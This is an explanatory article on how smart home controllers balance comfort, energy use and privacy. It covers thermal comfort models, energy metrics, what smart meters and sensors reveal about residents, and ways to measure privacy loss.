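# How home AI systems trade off comfort, energy use and privacy, and who sets the balance

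## What a home control system decides and where its goals collide

A home control system is the software that runs a dwelling's equipment, primarily heating and cooling but now, in many homes, also lights, blinds, appliances, door locks and cameras. These systems developed from the thermostat. A resident chooses a setpoint, the temperature to reach or hold, and the thermostat switches the furnace or air conditioner on and off to maintain it. Newer systems choose the setpoint themselves for much of the day, using sensor readings, phone locations, weather forecasts and electricity prices. The software that makes this choice, the home controller, may run in the wall unit, on a phone or on a company's servers. It has to trade off comfort, a lower energy bill and limits on what others know about the residents, who want all three but cannot always have them together.

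*Dramatic Things* (Cila, Lupetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a home where smart devices have conflicting goals for the window shades. On a scorching day, a resident stays in to watch a film. Sunlight falls on the screen, so the smart television sends a command to close the shades. The thermostat's program supports that command because closed shades help keep the indoor temperature stable. But the smart flowerpot holds a plant that needs direct sun, and the security camera's program calls for open shades so that outsiders can see someone is home, after a recent break-in on the street. Closing the shades would serve comfort and sustainability, while opening them would serve security and wellbeing, including the plant's.

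Each device in that scene does what its owner bought it for. A controller that obeys the latest command would run the shades up and down all afternoon, and one that follows the majority of commands couldn't choose because they are tied. Cila and colleagues invented the case for a study with professional actors. No flowerpot is that intelligent yet, but smart thermostats and security cameras already exist.

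### What the controller can change

Heating is where a home control system can affect energy use most. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 541 studies of how residents deal with heating systems (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning). According to government reports it cites, buildings in the world's cold and temperate zones account for about 30% of final energy use, and nearly half of that goes to heat. Fossil fuels still supply over 60% of heating demand.

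A controller can change the target temperature, start the heating earlier or later, or leave the equipment off when the weather can heat or cool the home instead. According to Google's *Natural Heating and Cooling*, the company's newest Nest thermostat may pause the heating on a sunny day and let the sun warm the home the rest of the way. It cannot open a window, so it reminds the resident to open one.

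A home control system can set the brightness, colour and timing of lights. Apple has a feature that adjusts lights in step with the sunrise. Google (2026) suggests commands such as starting the vacuum cleaner, lowering the blinds and changing the colour of a humidifier. Locks and cameras differ from these devices because they control access and information. Apple's *Home* app lets a household give visitors access to locks, garage doors and alarm systems for particular dates and times.

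Mistakes in some of these decisions are much more serious than in others. A room that is a degree too cold can be warmed within the hour, but opening a door for the wrong person or letting the wrong person watch a video clip can't be undone. A controller that treats all its actions as the same kind of adjustment will therefore handle some of them badly.

### The control loop

Korus-Du and colleagues compare the exchange between resident and heating system to a cycle of sensing, planning and acting. Splitting the planning in two and adding the resident's reply gives five steps: sense, predict, choose, act, and then accept or ignore an override. Google's fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat is a convenient example.

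The system senses temperature and humidity, and it uses a motion sensor and residents' phone locations to infer whether anyone is home. These readings capture little about the house. As Cila and colleagues explained to their actors, a thermostat can measure temperature but cannot detect a draught or poor insulation, so a resident can have cold feet even when the thermostat correctly reads 21 °C.

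Some home control systems use predictions to set the temperature. According to Google's *Adaptive Comfort and Adaptive Eco*, the thermostat adjusts the comfort temperature based on indoor humidity, the forecast and a model of the home's characteristics, and it may cool the house slightly more on a humid day. Other systems also predict when people will return. Apple's *Manage Activity History logging for Adaptive Temperature in the Home app* describes an option called Predict Arrival, which uses daily routines, Apple Maps, the calendar and other data to start heating or cooling before the first person gets back.

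A controller's choice of action depends on value judgments. The controller has objectives, which are quantities it is designed to raise or lower, such as discomfort or cost. When two objectives conflict, it needs a weight, a number that sets how much one counts against the other. For example, if the weight values avoiding an hour at one degree too cold at 30 cents, the controller will let the house cool by a degree for an hour to save 40 cents, but not to save 20.

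The thermostat maker ecobee gives residents something close to a weight in its version of demand response, which means reducing or shifting electricity use in response to grid requests or rising prices. Owners join their local programme with one tap and choose a level of comfort and savings on a slider from one to five, but ecobee's software sets how many degrees each level represents.

The controller then acts, with or without the resident's approval. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes an Automatic setting, in which the thermostat applies its changes to the heating schedule by itself, and a Suggestions setting, in which it waits for the resident to approve them.

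An override is a resident's manual change to a setting the controller has chosen, and products handle overrides differently. On a Siemens thermostat, an overridden setpoint returns to the scheduled one at the next transition in the schedule, according to Siemens' *Operating mode overview*. Google's Smart Schedule learns from the resident's adjustments. Turning up the heat for a cold guest therefore doesn't change the Siemens schedule, but it may slightly affect what the Nest learns about the household's preferences.

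A controller could also override a resident's order. In another of Cila and colleagues' scenes, the resident orders the curtains closed because the sun makes it hard to read a document on her phone, but the flowerpot and camera reopen them.

### Three sources of conflict

Much home automation consists of rules with a trigger and an action, such as turning off the light if the television is on. In *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes*, Huang, Chaki and colleagues (2023) define a conflict as an undesirable situation that arises when connected devices (the internet of things, or IoT) operate at the same time and place. They stress that a conflict can arise even when each rule is correct on its own. In their example, a heating application tries to close a window because the air conditioner is on, while a ventilation application tries to open it because the air is stale.

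That is a conflict between devices over one resource. Rules that control different devices can also conflict if they push the same property of the room in opposite directions, as when one rule cools the air and another lets in summer heat. Most of these conflicts are a nuisance, but some are dangerous. Huang and colleagues mention a conflict that disables a sprinkler during a fire.

Conflicts also arise when residents want different things, even if no rule is at fault. One partner may like the living room at 22 °C, while the other turns it back to 19 °C. Cila and colleagues, whose classification of conflicts comes from earlier work by Niemantsverdriet and colleagues, report that researchers consider these cases hard to resolve automatically, because the system would have to track each person and tell their preferences and intentions apart. To settle the disagreement fairly, a controller would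 need to know who is in the room and what each of them likes, which may be more than either partner wants it to know.

Conflicts also arise within one person. A resident comes in chilled and wants the room warmer, but the thermostat holds it below 20 °C to save energy. If she bought it for that purpose, her wish for warmth conflicts with her own goal of saving energy. Cila and colleagues found that engineers have given this kind of conflict less attention than the others. The one technical exception they knew of, by Funk and colleagues, separates long-term intentions, such as losing weight, from short-term preferences, such as eating an ice cream.

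The conflict in the curtain case is between the goals of the people who bought the devices. Somebody bought the thermostat to lower bills, and somebody bought the camera out of worry about burglars. They may be two people with different goals or one person whose own goals conflict. An engineer could settle how the shades move by giving the camera priority over the thermostat, but this would also rank security above comfort and saving for everyone in the house, possibly without anyone having chosen that ranking.

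### What each value asks for

Comfort is partly physical. Korus-Du and colleagues list air temperature, the radiant warmth of surrounding surfaces, air movement and humidity among the conditions that heating systems regulate. Comfort is also psychological and social, since people judge warmth by habit and by what others in the house will tolerate. At the extremes, it becomes a matter of health, because inadequate indoor temperatures can harm vulnerable people.

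Saving energy usually serves two aims, lowering the household's bills and benefiting other people who share the grid and the climate. ecobee advertises both, saying that its thermostats preheat or precool a home while energy is cheap and that owners can earn up to $125 from their energy provider by accepting minor temperature changes when local demand peaks. The payment makes sense only because letting one home get slightly warmer at those times benefits everyone else on the grid. The aims can conflict because the cheapest hour for electricity may not be the cleanest, and a household that cares about only one aim would then want a different schedule from one that cares about both.

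Privacy concerns who may know what, so it depends on the particular people involved and cannot be measured the way temperature can. Apple's Adaptive Temperature, for example, uses information about whether anyone is home. The thermostat receives instructions but nobody's location, and Apple receives neither the location nor the record of comings and goings. The household can see that record in a log called Activity History, which shows when the home changes between occupied and empty but names no one. In a two-person home, it is not hard to work out who came or went. Only the owner, or a resident with permission to edit accessories, can switch off the log or the feature. Anyone else can stop their own phone from sharing its location with the Home app, but that also affects every other function in the app that depends on it.

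Saving energy already requires some of this information, since a controller has to know the house is empty before it lets the temperature drift. Security often requires much more. On 27 May 2026 Google announced that residents could describe an event in ordinary words, have a camera watch for it, and use it to trigger any other device in the home. Its examples include a raccoon near the bin and "Luke gets out of car", which requires face recognition. Earlier that month the company had suggested asking the voice assistant "When did the nanny come home?" and "Where is my wife's car?" Such questions are useful to a worried parent, but they also let one member of the household look up the nanny's working hours or the wife's movements.

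A home system can sometimes increase security without increasing monitoring. An indoor camera by LG, part of the Home Collection that Apple announced in October 2026, tilts down and stops monitoring as soon as the first member of the household returns. The system must therefore detect arrivals at the door to protect privacy in the living room. In the curtain case, by contrast, security reduces privacy, because the open shades deter burglars by showing the whole street that someone is in.

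### What is on sale in late 2026, and what is still research

Most of the automatic features that makers now sell control temperature. Google's thermostats can switch to energy-saving Eco temperatures when no one is home. Google's *Nest Thermostat Temperature Adjustment Features* also describes Seasonal Savings, a programme that residents opt into each summer or winter. It adjusts the schedule over three weeks, typically by up to 1 °C, and responds to residents' changes. ecobee's thermostats automatically lower or raise the temperature when people leave and restore it when they return, but when the household's routine shifts, they only recommend a new schedule.

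Apple's Adaptive Temperature distinguishes between an occupied home, an empty one, and one that has been empty for more than 24 hours or whose members are all a certain distance away. It works through other companies' hardware. 9to5Mac (2026) reported in April that Aqara's W200 thermostat supports it, and Wilmot (2026) reported in October, in *Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature is coming to Honeywell Home's smart thermostats*, that owners of Honeywell Home thermostats would get it without buying new equipment. Lewis (2026) reports in *Apple and Schneider’s new smart thermostat could help cut your electric bill* that the thermostat Schneider Electric developed with Apple will arrive in the United States and Canada in early 2027. Apple's software can shift heating and cooling to cleaner, lower-cost hours in homes with compatible utility plans in the contiguous United States.

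Home control systems are also gaining features for locks and cameras. In *From easier entry to smarter savings, here’s what’s new in Google Home*, Alexander (2026) announced on the company's blog that Google's November update brought keyless entry and smarter audio alerts. On 29 October, ecobee began offering an opt-in, AI-written daily summary of the home. Quintet (2026) reported in *Ecobee App Adds Daily AI Home Summary Starting Today* that tools to group security alerts and describe camera clips would follow by the end of the year.

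A maker's description is good evidence of what a feature does but weak evidence of how well it works. Google promises that Seasonal Savings works "without sacrificing comfort", but that is for the people in the house to judge. Reliability is also still a problem. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) described turning off the bedroom lights and seeing who is at the door as recurring problems for Google's customers, and the November update included fixes for live video on older Nest cameras.

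Research systems attempt more. Huang and colleagues list experimental homes such as MavHome, the Aware Home and the Gator Tech Smart House, as well as WITSCare, which links devices to residents' locations and activities to help older people live independently. They also survey methods for catching conflicts between rules, including model checking, which searches a system's possible states for any that should never occur.

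The products give residents different kinds of control over comfort, energy use and privacy. ecobee puts comfort and savings at opposite ends of one slider, so residents can trade a little of one for a little of the other. Apple's privacy settings are on/off switches for the log and for sharing the phone's location. A resident who would give up some privacy for a large saving, but not for a small one, has to work out the saving before setting the switch.

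## How comfort and energy use are measured

To trade comfort for savings, a controller needs a number for each. No meter measures comfort directly, so engineers estimate it from room conditions, outdoor weather or residents' past answers about their comfort. Energy use is metered, but a household can count it in kilowatt-hours, money, carbon emissions or strain on the grid, and the best choice by one of these measures may be the worst by another.

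### Fanger's predicted mean vote

The standard estimate of comfort is the predicted mean vote (PMV), which the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published in 1970. It is the predicted average rating that a large group of people would give a room on a seven-point scale, from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot).

The calculation takes six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, the radiant temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two describe the person: clothing insulation and metabolic rate, which is the heat a body produces at a given level of activity. Fanger's equations compare the heat a body produces with the heat it would lose in that room if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. The difference, L, becomes a vote:

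PMV = (0.303 × e^(−0.036M) + 0.028) × L

M is the metabolic rate, and both M and L are in watts per square metre of skin. If the body would lose more heat than it produces, L is negative and the vote is on the cold side.

For someone working at a desk in light summer clothes, in still air at 22 °C and 60% humidity, with walls as warm as the air, the equations give −0.75, close to "slightly cool". At the same thermostat reading, the result rises to about +0.2 if they change into trousers, a long-sleeved shirt and a jacket, or to almost exactly zero if they keep the summer clothes but do light work on their feet.

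A second formula turns the vote into a predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD):

PPD = 100 − 95 × e^(−0.03353 × PMV⁴ − 0.2179 × PMV²)

Even in an ideal room, with a PMV of 0, the predicted share of dissatisfied people is 5%. It rises to about 10% at a PMV of 0.5 in either direction, about 26% at 1 and about 77% at 2. *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) explains that "dissatisfied" here means a vote of 2 or more in either direction, so the term includes someone who feels cool and likes it but not someone who feels slightly cool and hates it.

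Home equipment can't supply most of the inputs to PMV. An ordinary thermostat doesn't measure draughts or, as Korus-Du and colleagues note, the radiant effect of surfaces such as a cold window beside the sofa. Research controllers have similar gaps. *ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a controller built on a large language model in a simulated five-zone office, with the goal of reducing both energy use and PMV-based discomfort in occupied zones. Every 15 minutes the controller received temperatures, humidity, occupancy, weather and power use, but nothing about clothing or activity. In a real home, someone would have to assume those values. An engineer who assumes that everyone wears a jumper in winter is choosing a cooler house with lower bills, which will be less comfortable for anyone who doesn't wear one.

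### How often the prediction is right

Cheung and colleagues checked PMV against 56,771 votes from field studies around the world. It matched the person's own vote 34% of the time, and only 25% of the time in homes, possibly because people at home have more ways to adjust. On average, it was off by one full step on the scale. About two in five of the votes were "neutral", so always predicting "neutral" would have been right more often. A model based only on air temperature also beat PMV. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* reports similar accuracy for PMV in a Chinese database of 41,977 records, with 41.2% in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% in buildings running without heating or cooling.

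Fanger designed PMV to predict a group's average sensation. Cheung and colleagues tested it on group averages as well as individuals, and the average sensation people reported moved by only 0.41 of a step for each step of PMV. Rooms that should have felt cold or hot felt only mildly so to the average occupant. A controller that relies on PMV will therefore tend to heat and cool more than people need, using extra energy to meet a textbook idea of comfort. PMV also underestimates discomfort in rooms it rates neutral. The formula predicts 5% dissatisfaction there, but occupants called conditions unacceptable in about 25% of votes.

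The model fits some people worse than others. Fanger based it on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 subjects, most of them college-aged. The current international standard for the calculation, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), applies to "healthy men and women" and was written for workplaces, although it allows other uses. The 2025 revision deleted the text on adaptation and diversity, and the standard now refers readers to separate documents for guidance on national differences and on people with disabilities.

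Many homes include people who don't fit that description. Older people can produce less heat and sweat less effectively, according to research reviewed by Korus-Du and colleagues, and chronic heart, metabolic or neurological conditions can further limit control of body temperature. Sex differences in metabolic rate and hormones also affect which temperatures people prefer. A controller that uses one standard metabolic rate for a whole household will suit the members closest to that rate.

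### Predicting comfort from the weather

The adaptive model drops the heat balance and starts from the observation that people get used to the season. They dress differently, open windows and expect different temperatures in July than in January. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, give the usual formula for the neutral temperature, the one at which people feel neither warm nor cool:

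Tn = 0.31 × Trm + 17.8

Trm is a running average of recent outdoor temperatures. When it is 25 °C, the neutral indoor temperature is 0.31 × 25 + 17.8, or about 25.6 °C. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe fixed setpoints of 20 °C in winter and 24 °C in summer as conventional. An air conditioner set to 24 °C would cool the same home by about another 1.5 °C, so the choice of comfort model can change the electricity bill even if no resident touches a setting.

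But the formula applies only under narrow conditions. According to *Comfort models*, the manual for the comfort-calculation software pythermalcomfort, the American standard ASHRAE 55 allows the adaptive model only in spaces that the occupants ventilate themselves, with no mechanical heating or cooling running. Occupants must be free to change their clothes, and the average outdoor temperature must be between 10 and 33.5 °C. These conditions exclude most of the hours when a home controller is needed, including the whole heating season in a cold country.

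Engineers use adaptive principles anyway. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite earlier work in which thermostats based on these principles and occupancy could cut energy use by 30–50%, even in air-conditioned buildings. A saving that large is a good reason to try higher summer setpoints, but it isn't evidence that people used to air conditioning will find them comfortable.

### Learning one person's preferences

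A personal comfort model predicts whether one person would like to be cooler, warmer or unchanged. The person reports this preference repeatedly, and software learns which conditions go with which answer. Hirsch, Ceplak and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models*, tested such models on two groups: 20 people in Singapore over six months, and 72 office workers who wore a smartwatch and a smart ring for four weeks and received seven short surveys a day.

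The personal models did better than PMV on a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, where 1 is perfect. Their median score was 0.51 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, compared with 0.33 and 0.31 for PMV. Their accuracy was 0.74 and 0.78, but always predicting the most common answer would have achieved 0.70 and 0.75. Most people are content most of the time, so a model can have high accuracy and still miss nearly every moment when someone wants a change. One participant in Singapore answered "no change" 225 times out of 231, and that person's model was 97% accurate even though it got the other six answers wrong.

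Those six answers matter most for a home controller. If a maker advertises plain accuracy, its system can score well by leaving people as they are, which is cheap and suits residents who rarely complain. The other score gives more weight to the times when someone is too hot or too cold.

Personal models also need many survey answers from each person. Earlier studies put the number at 60 to 200, and Hirsch and colleagues saw no clear levelling-off even for the participants who had answered most. Guests and children too young for surveys get no model. As a shortcut, Quintana and colleagues had proposed grouping people by personality, life satisfaction or a few early answers and borrowing predictions from similar people. In the replication, which Quintana co-authored, none of these group models beat guessing based on how often each answer occurs. More intimate data may not help much either.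 Among the 72 office workers, room temperature had a correlation of 0.45 with people's reported preference, while heart rate had one of 0.02.

### Degree-hours, discomfort and danger

Many controllers need a simpler measure that they can add up over a day. One such measure is the degree-hour, a difference of one degree Celsius from the preferred temperature for one hour. If the preferred temperature is 21 °C and the room stays at 19 °C for three hours, the total is six degree-hours. A thermostat can calculate this from its own readings, without surveys or guesses about clothing.

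This simple measure depends on several choices. For the couple who disagree over 22 °C and 19 °C, four hours at 19 °C count as twelve degree-hours of discomfort if the target is 22 °C and none if it is 19 °C. The usual sum treats a degree too warm as equal to a degree too cold, although a resident can put on a jumper more easily than cool down in a heatwave. It also treats three hours at two degrees too cold as equal to one hour at six degrees too cold. An engineer who thinks the single colder hour is worse can square the deviations before adding them, which gives 12 for the three milder hours and 36 for the colder one. A controller that uses squares will use more energy to prevent short extremes and less to remove a slight chill.

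These sums all measure discomfort rather than danger. With a preferred temperature of 21 °C, sixty hours at 20 °C and four hours at 6 °C both come to sixty degree-hours, although the first is barely noticeable and the second could harm a frail person. Predicted mean vote (PMV) doesn't solve this problem, because ISO restricts it to moderate conditions and covers extreme heat and cold in other standards. Residents' votes don't solve it either, since a person whose body regulates heat poorly may be at risk before complaining. A designer who wants to protect health therefore has to add a temperature limit that the system must keep to regardless of savings, and set it for the most vulnerable person in the home.

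### Four ways to count energy

Kilowatt-hours are the simplest measure of energy use, but they don't show how much the household benefited from that energy. As Korus-Du and colleagues point out, low consumption can mean an efficient home, a family that chooses to live in one warm room, or people living in harmful cold because they can't afford heating. A controller that scores itself only on kilowatt-hours would count all three as successes.

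Energy savings also have to be measured against a baseline. Households in inefficient homes often use less energy than engineering models predict because they already economise. After an upgrade, some start heating their homes properly, so their consumption falls less than expected. Rewarding households for cutting their own past use therefore favours those that used to heat every room.

Cost is calculated by multiplying the energy used in each hour by that hour's price. Carbon emissions are calculated the same way, using the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour at that time instead of the price. Peak demand is the highest rate of energy use, in kilowatts, for either the home or the whole grid. The best hour to run even a simple job can depend on which of these measures is used.

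Suppose a controller has to heat a tank of water, which takes 3 kW for one hour, and can start at 2 am, 1 pm or 6 pm. A car charges at 7 kW during the 2 am hour, and nothing else in the home draws much. The figures are hypothetical and ignore the heat the tank loses while it stands.

| Start | Price per kWh | CO₂ per kWh | Cost | CO₂ | Home's peak that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 am | 12 cents | 450 g | 36 cents | 1,350 g | 10 kW |
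| 1 pm | 20 cents | 150 g | 60 cents | 450 g | 7 kW |
| 6 pm | 40 cents | 400 g | 120 cents | 1,200 g | 7 kW |

All three start times use the same number of kilowatt-hours. Starting at 2 am costs the least but emits the most carbon, while starting at 1 pm emits by far the least. This can happen because a supplier may set low prices at night, when demand is low, while emissions depend on which power stations are running. On this imaginary grid, solar panels supply much of the power at midday and gas plants supply most of it at night.

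Moving the job from 2 am to 1 pm adds 24 cents to the bill and avoids 900 g of carbon dioxide, or about $267 a tonne. A controller that minimises the bill will run the job at 2 am, which implicitly values the avoided emissions at less than that, whether or not anyone in the house agrees. The result can also depend on how the engineer counts carbon, because the average emissions of all the plants running at 1 pm may be low even if the plant that would supply the extra 3 kWh burns gas.

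The 2 am start also gives the home its highest peak, because the heater and the car run together. One home's 10 kW has little effect on the grid, but if thousands of controllers follow the same tariff, they can create a new peak in the cheap hour. The grid's usual peak in this example is at 6 pm, when people come home and cook. Programmes like the one ecobee advertises pay households to use less during these usual peaks.

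Measuring energy use by cost favours whoever pays the bill, which is the landlord if the rent includes heating. A time-varying tariff also favours households with flexible days. Korus-Du and colleagues report that morning and evening demand follows meals, bathing, school and care, so it may not respond to prices when those activities are hard to move. For example, a parent who has to bathe children at 6 pm pays the evening rate whatever controller the home uses.

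### What the measures leave out

People have long kept warm without heating a whole house by using blankets, hot drinks, thick socks or one warm room, most of which use very little energy. A degree-hour count doesn't include any of these. If a resident spends four hours under a blanket at 18 °C and the preferred temperature in the software is 21 °C, the controller records twelve degree-hours of discomfort, which counts in favour of turning on the heating. PMV could include the blanket as extra insulation, but only if the controller received that information.

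*Do smart homes know what people want* (Wilhite and Diamond, 2017) argues that automation in smart homes discounts residents' own knowledge of how to stay comfortable. It also argues that building codes and engineering norms have standardised indoor temperature at around 22 °C, although people are comfortable across a much wider range. People who spend their lives in air-conditioned rooms then get used to the cold. The paper describes an Oslo apartment building with automatic shading and ventilation, where most residents managed heat and fresh air by overriding the thermostat and opening windows and balcony doors. Most of those interviewed preferred to control heat and draughts themselves.

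That preference may itself be part of comfort. Korus-Du and colleagues cite evidence that a sense of control can make people more accepting of a room even before its temperature changes. Thermometers don't measure this effect, so a controller that achieves perfect temperature readings by locking the windows could leave people less comfortable than before.

A controller needs a measurable target because software can't use a resident's know-how to decide when to start a furnace, and a poor number that residents can correct is more useful than none. Wilhite and Diamond want designs flexible enough for different households, not homes without controls. The target doesn't have to be narrow. It can be a band of temperatures within which the controller uses no energy for heating or cooling. With a band from 18 to 25 °C, the heating stays off for a resident under a blanket, and anyone who is still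 cold can turn it up.

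## What home sensors reveal and how privacy loss is measured

The readings a controller uses to score comfort and energy use also reveal information about the people in the house. A power reading can show that someone boiled a kettle at 6 am, and a motion sensor can show that nobody slept at home. How much an outsider learns depends on how often the sensor reports and what the outsider already knows about the household.

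### Electricity use

A smart meter records only a home's total electricity use. Load disaggregation means working out from that total which appliances are running, a problem that George Hart set out in 1992. The total is a sum:

P(t) = p₁(t) + p₂(t) + … + pₙ(t) + e(t)

P is the meter reading at time t, each p is the power of one appliance, and e is measurement error. The software receives only P and has to recover the rest. This is possible because appliances differ in how much power they draw and for how long. Typical figures from British homes, given by Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, are 94 W for a fridge, 1,281 W for a microwave and 2,729 W for a kettle. With another 60 W for devices that never switch off, a hypothetical breakfast looks like this:

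| Time | What is running | Meter reading |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | Fridge | 154 W |
| 7:02 | Fridge, kettle | 2,883 W |
| 7:05 | Fridge | 154 W |
| 7:06 | Fridge, microwave | 1,435 W |
| 7:07 | Nothing but the devices that are always on | 60 W |

The jump of 2,729 W at 7:02 points to the kettle. The drop of 1,375 W at 7:07 is harder to identify. The fridge and microwave stop together, but a washing machine (551 W) and a dishwasher (836 W) stopping together would produce almost the same drop (1,387 W). Timing distinguishes the two pairs, because in the datasets used in *Ask for Any Appliance* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a microwave typically runs for about a minute, while a dishwasher cycle in the British homes typically takes more than an hour.

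Researchers usually report accuracy as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real use that the software detects). Ombiro used readings taken every eight seconds in 20 British homes. The score was 0.548 when the software had trained on data from the same homes and 0.447 in homes it had never seen. In unseen homes, 51% of the software's "kettle on" labels were correct, and it detected 37% of the moments when a kettle was on. A neural network with a better-tuned detection threshold raised the overall score to 0.496.

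Plain accuracy is as misleading here as it was for personal comfort models. Two of Ombiro's models never detected a microwave but were still 99.6% accurate, because microwaves are nearly always off.

Wang and colleagues built a single model that looks for any appliance a user describes in words. It scored 0.556 on average across three datasets, but in two of them the test data came from later periods in homes the model had trained on. It scored about 0.32 in two British homes it had not trained on. The model is 15 megabytes and responds in about five milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so anyone who has the readings can try it.

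An observer with data from inside the home does better. Zhang and Mustafa (2026), in *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, trained six methods on ten days of appliance data from one British house. Using one reading a minute, the methods averaged 0.77 on a separate day in that house. The same procedure in an American house gave 0.49. Few strangers would have such training data, but a company that sells both smart plugs and an energy app might.

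Meters that record less often reveal much less about individual appliances. Irish meters record one total every half hour, and in that total three minutes of kettle use looks the same as a little over six minutes of microwave use. Nanjundamurthy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Questionnaire-Guided Disaggregation of Energy Appliance Use for Domestic Smart Meter Data*, tried to split one Irish home's use into nine categories and compared the result with the energy supplier's estimates. A questionnaire about the household gave an average error of 3.34 percentage points without meter data and 3.17 with it. Meter data alone gave an error of 18.08. Large loads still show up in half-hourly data. The system detected substantial electric-car charging in 283 of 2,968 Irish homes, although nobody had records to check those detections against.

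These scores overstate how safe the residents are. An observer can learn when someone gets up without detecting every use of the kettle, because a month of partial detections will show the pattern. The scores are also weak evidence about homes where air conditioners and electric water boilers use much of the power, because most datasets are from the United States and Britain (Athanasoulias, 2025, *Edge-Optimized Deep Learning & Pattern Recognition Techniques for Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring*).

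A smart plug avoids most of the difficulty because it measures only what is plugged into it. *PFirewall* (2019) describes an outlet that powered a microwave, a kettle and a stove, and an app that switched it off when the resident left home. The app needed only to detect whether the resident was home, but the outlet also reported its power use. From three days of those reports, the researchers identified appliance activity with 95.7% precision and 92% recall.

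### Thermostat logs and presence sensors

By 2018, researchers had used data from home devices without a camera or microphone to infer when people were home, when they worked and when they slept. Yet several participants in *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) doubted that such devices posed a risk, including one who believed a thermostat could reveal only the temperature of the house.

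A modern thermostat log reveals much of a household's routine with little need for inference. ecobee's customers can donate their logs to research without their names. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) reports that the logs contain readings every five minutes, motion-sensor data, scheduled periods labelled "awake", "away", "home" and "sleep", and automatic switches to "away" based on motion or phone location. According to *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), donors may also give their city, the number of occupants, and the size and age of the house. The 2019 study concentrated on 1,410 homes with a single occupant to avoid having to separate one resident's behaviour from another's, so each of those logs records the behaviour of one person.

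Combining sensors makes the picture more intimate. The *PFirewall* researchers could work out bathroom habits from motion and humidity readings in a test apartment.

### Why a head count can identify people

A sensor that only counts the people in each room can still reveal who they are. Jia, Dong and colleagues (2016) explain how in *Privacy-Enhanced Architecture for Occupancy-based HVAC Control*. Suppose the count in a meeting room falls from two to one as the count in a private office rises to one. An observer can use the office directory to identify who moved, then follow that person from room to room. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which Wang and Tague reconstructed individual movements this way with over 90% accuracy, using side information such as a directory and people's usual movements.

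Their own test used movement records from four people in a 15-zone office building. They assumed an insider who knew the directory and had learned each person's habits from a few days of data. Using the head counts, the insider located people correctly 96.81% of the time. Always guessing "outside the building" would have been right 77% of the time, because people spend most of the day elsewhere. The head counts eliminated about six in seven of the errors from that guess.

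Both results concern workplaces. In a simulation with 15 people, Jia and colleagues found that the counts revealed less about individuals, because each movement could belong to more people. Homes usually have fewer people, so counts reveal more about each of them. If one person lives there, the count records that person's movements, and no directory is needed to identify them. If two people live there, each knows where they were, so either can subtract themselves from the count and find the other.

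Homes also differ from offices in ways that make inference harder for a stranger. Couples share a bedroom, so there may be no equivalent of a private office to tell them apart. Jia and colleagues' model also assumes that people move independently, but families often move together, such as when they sit down to dinner. The office figures therefore can't be applied to a family home. However, someone who knows the household is more likely than a stranger to read its occupancy log. A partner, parent or landlord may have access to the app and already know who sleeps where.

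### Cameras, microphones and wireless traffic

A camera directly shows who people are, what they are doing and whom they are with. It may not need a clear view of a face to identify someone. Hall (2026), in *Google Home cameras will soon recognise you through your fashion sense*, reported in June that Google's cameras would begin to recognise people by their clothes.

Voice assistants can capture conversations and the voices of people who never chose to use them. Even a plain command carries information, since a request to turn on the hall light at 3 am shows that someone is awake. Seymour (2020) points out in *Re-Thinking Smartness* that residents may find it extremely difficult to tell when a device is recording, or whether it processes the recording at home or sends it to a company's servers.

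Some of this information leaks without any company's involvement. *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) tested what a person in the next apartment could learn from the timing, size and radio characteristics of wireless messages. Ordinary hardware, a free network-analysis program and simple scripts were enough to reproduce known attacks in a real apartment, including ones that reveal which devices are present and when residents use them.

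### Three ways to measure the loss

The thermostat of a woman who lives alone might log "home" or "away" every five minutes. A stranger who knows nothing about her habits would think she is equally likely to be in or out at 2 pm next Tuesday. Mutual information, differential privacy and contextual integrity are different ways to describe the privacy she loses if the stranger gets the log.

Mutual information measures how much one observation reduces uncertainty about something else. Jia and colleagues define it as

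I(X; V) = H(X) − H(X | V)

X is the private fact, here whether she is home, and V is the log entry. H(X) is the stranger's uncertainty before seeing the entry, and H(X | V) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If she is equally likely to be home or out, H(X) is one bit. An accurate log removes all of that uncertainty, so the privacy loss is one bit. If software flips a random 10% of the entries before anyone sees them, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the loss falls to 0.53 bits.

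This measure doesn't depend on which inference method the stranger uses, and Jia and colleagues found that the insider in their office located people correctly more often when the counts carried more mutual information. But someone has to specify the private fact and assume what the stranger already knows. The measure is also an average, so it gives little weight to rare events. Suppose the woman spends one night a year away from home and wants to keep only that night secret. An accurate log exposes it with certainty, yet the mutual information for a given night is only about 0.03 bits, because on nearly every night she is at home, as anyone would have guessed without the log.

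Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what an observer sees. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. A method of publishing data satisfies it at level ε if adding, removing or changing one person's record alters the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger protection. The guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows.

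Differential privacy works well for totals across many homes. A thermostat maker could publish how many of 10,000 homes were empty at 2 pm, after adding random noise that shifts the total by about ten homes on average. This gives an ε of 0.1, which means that including the woman's data changes the probability of any published total by at most about 10.5%. The total is still useful to a grid planner.

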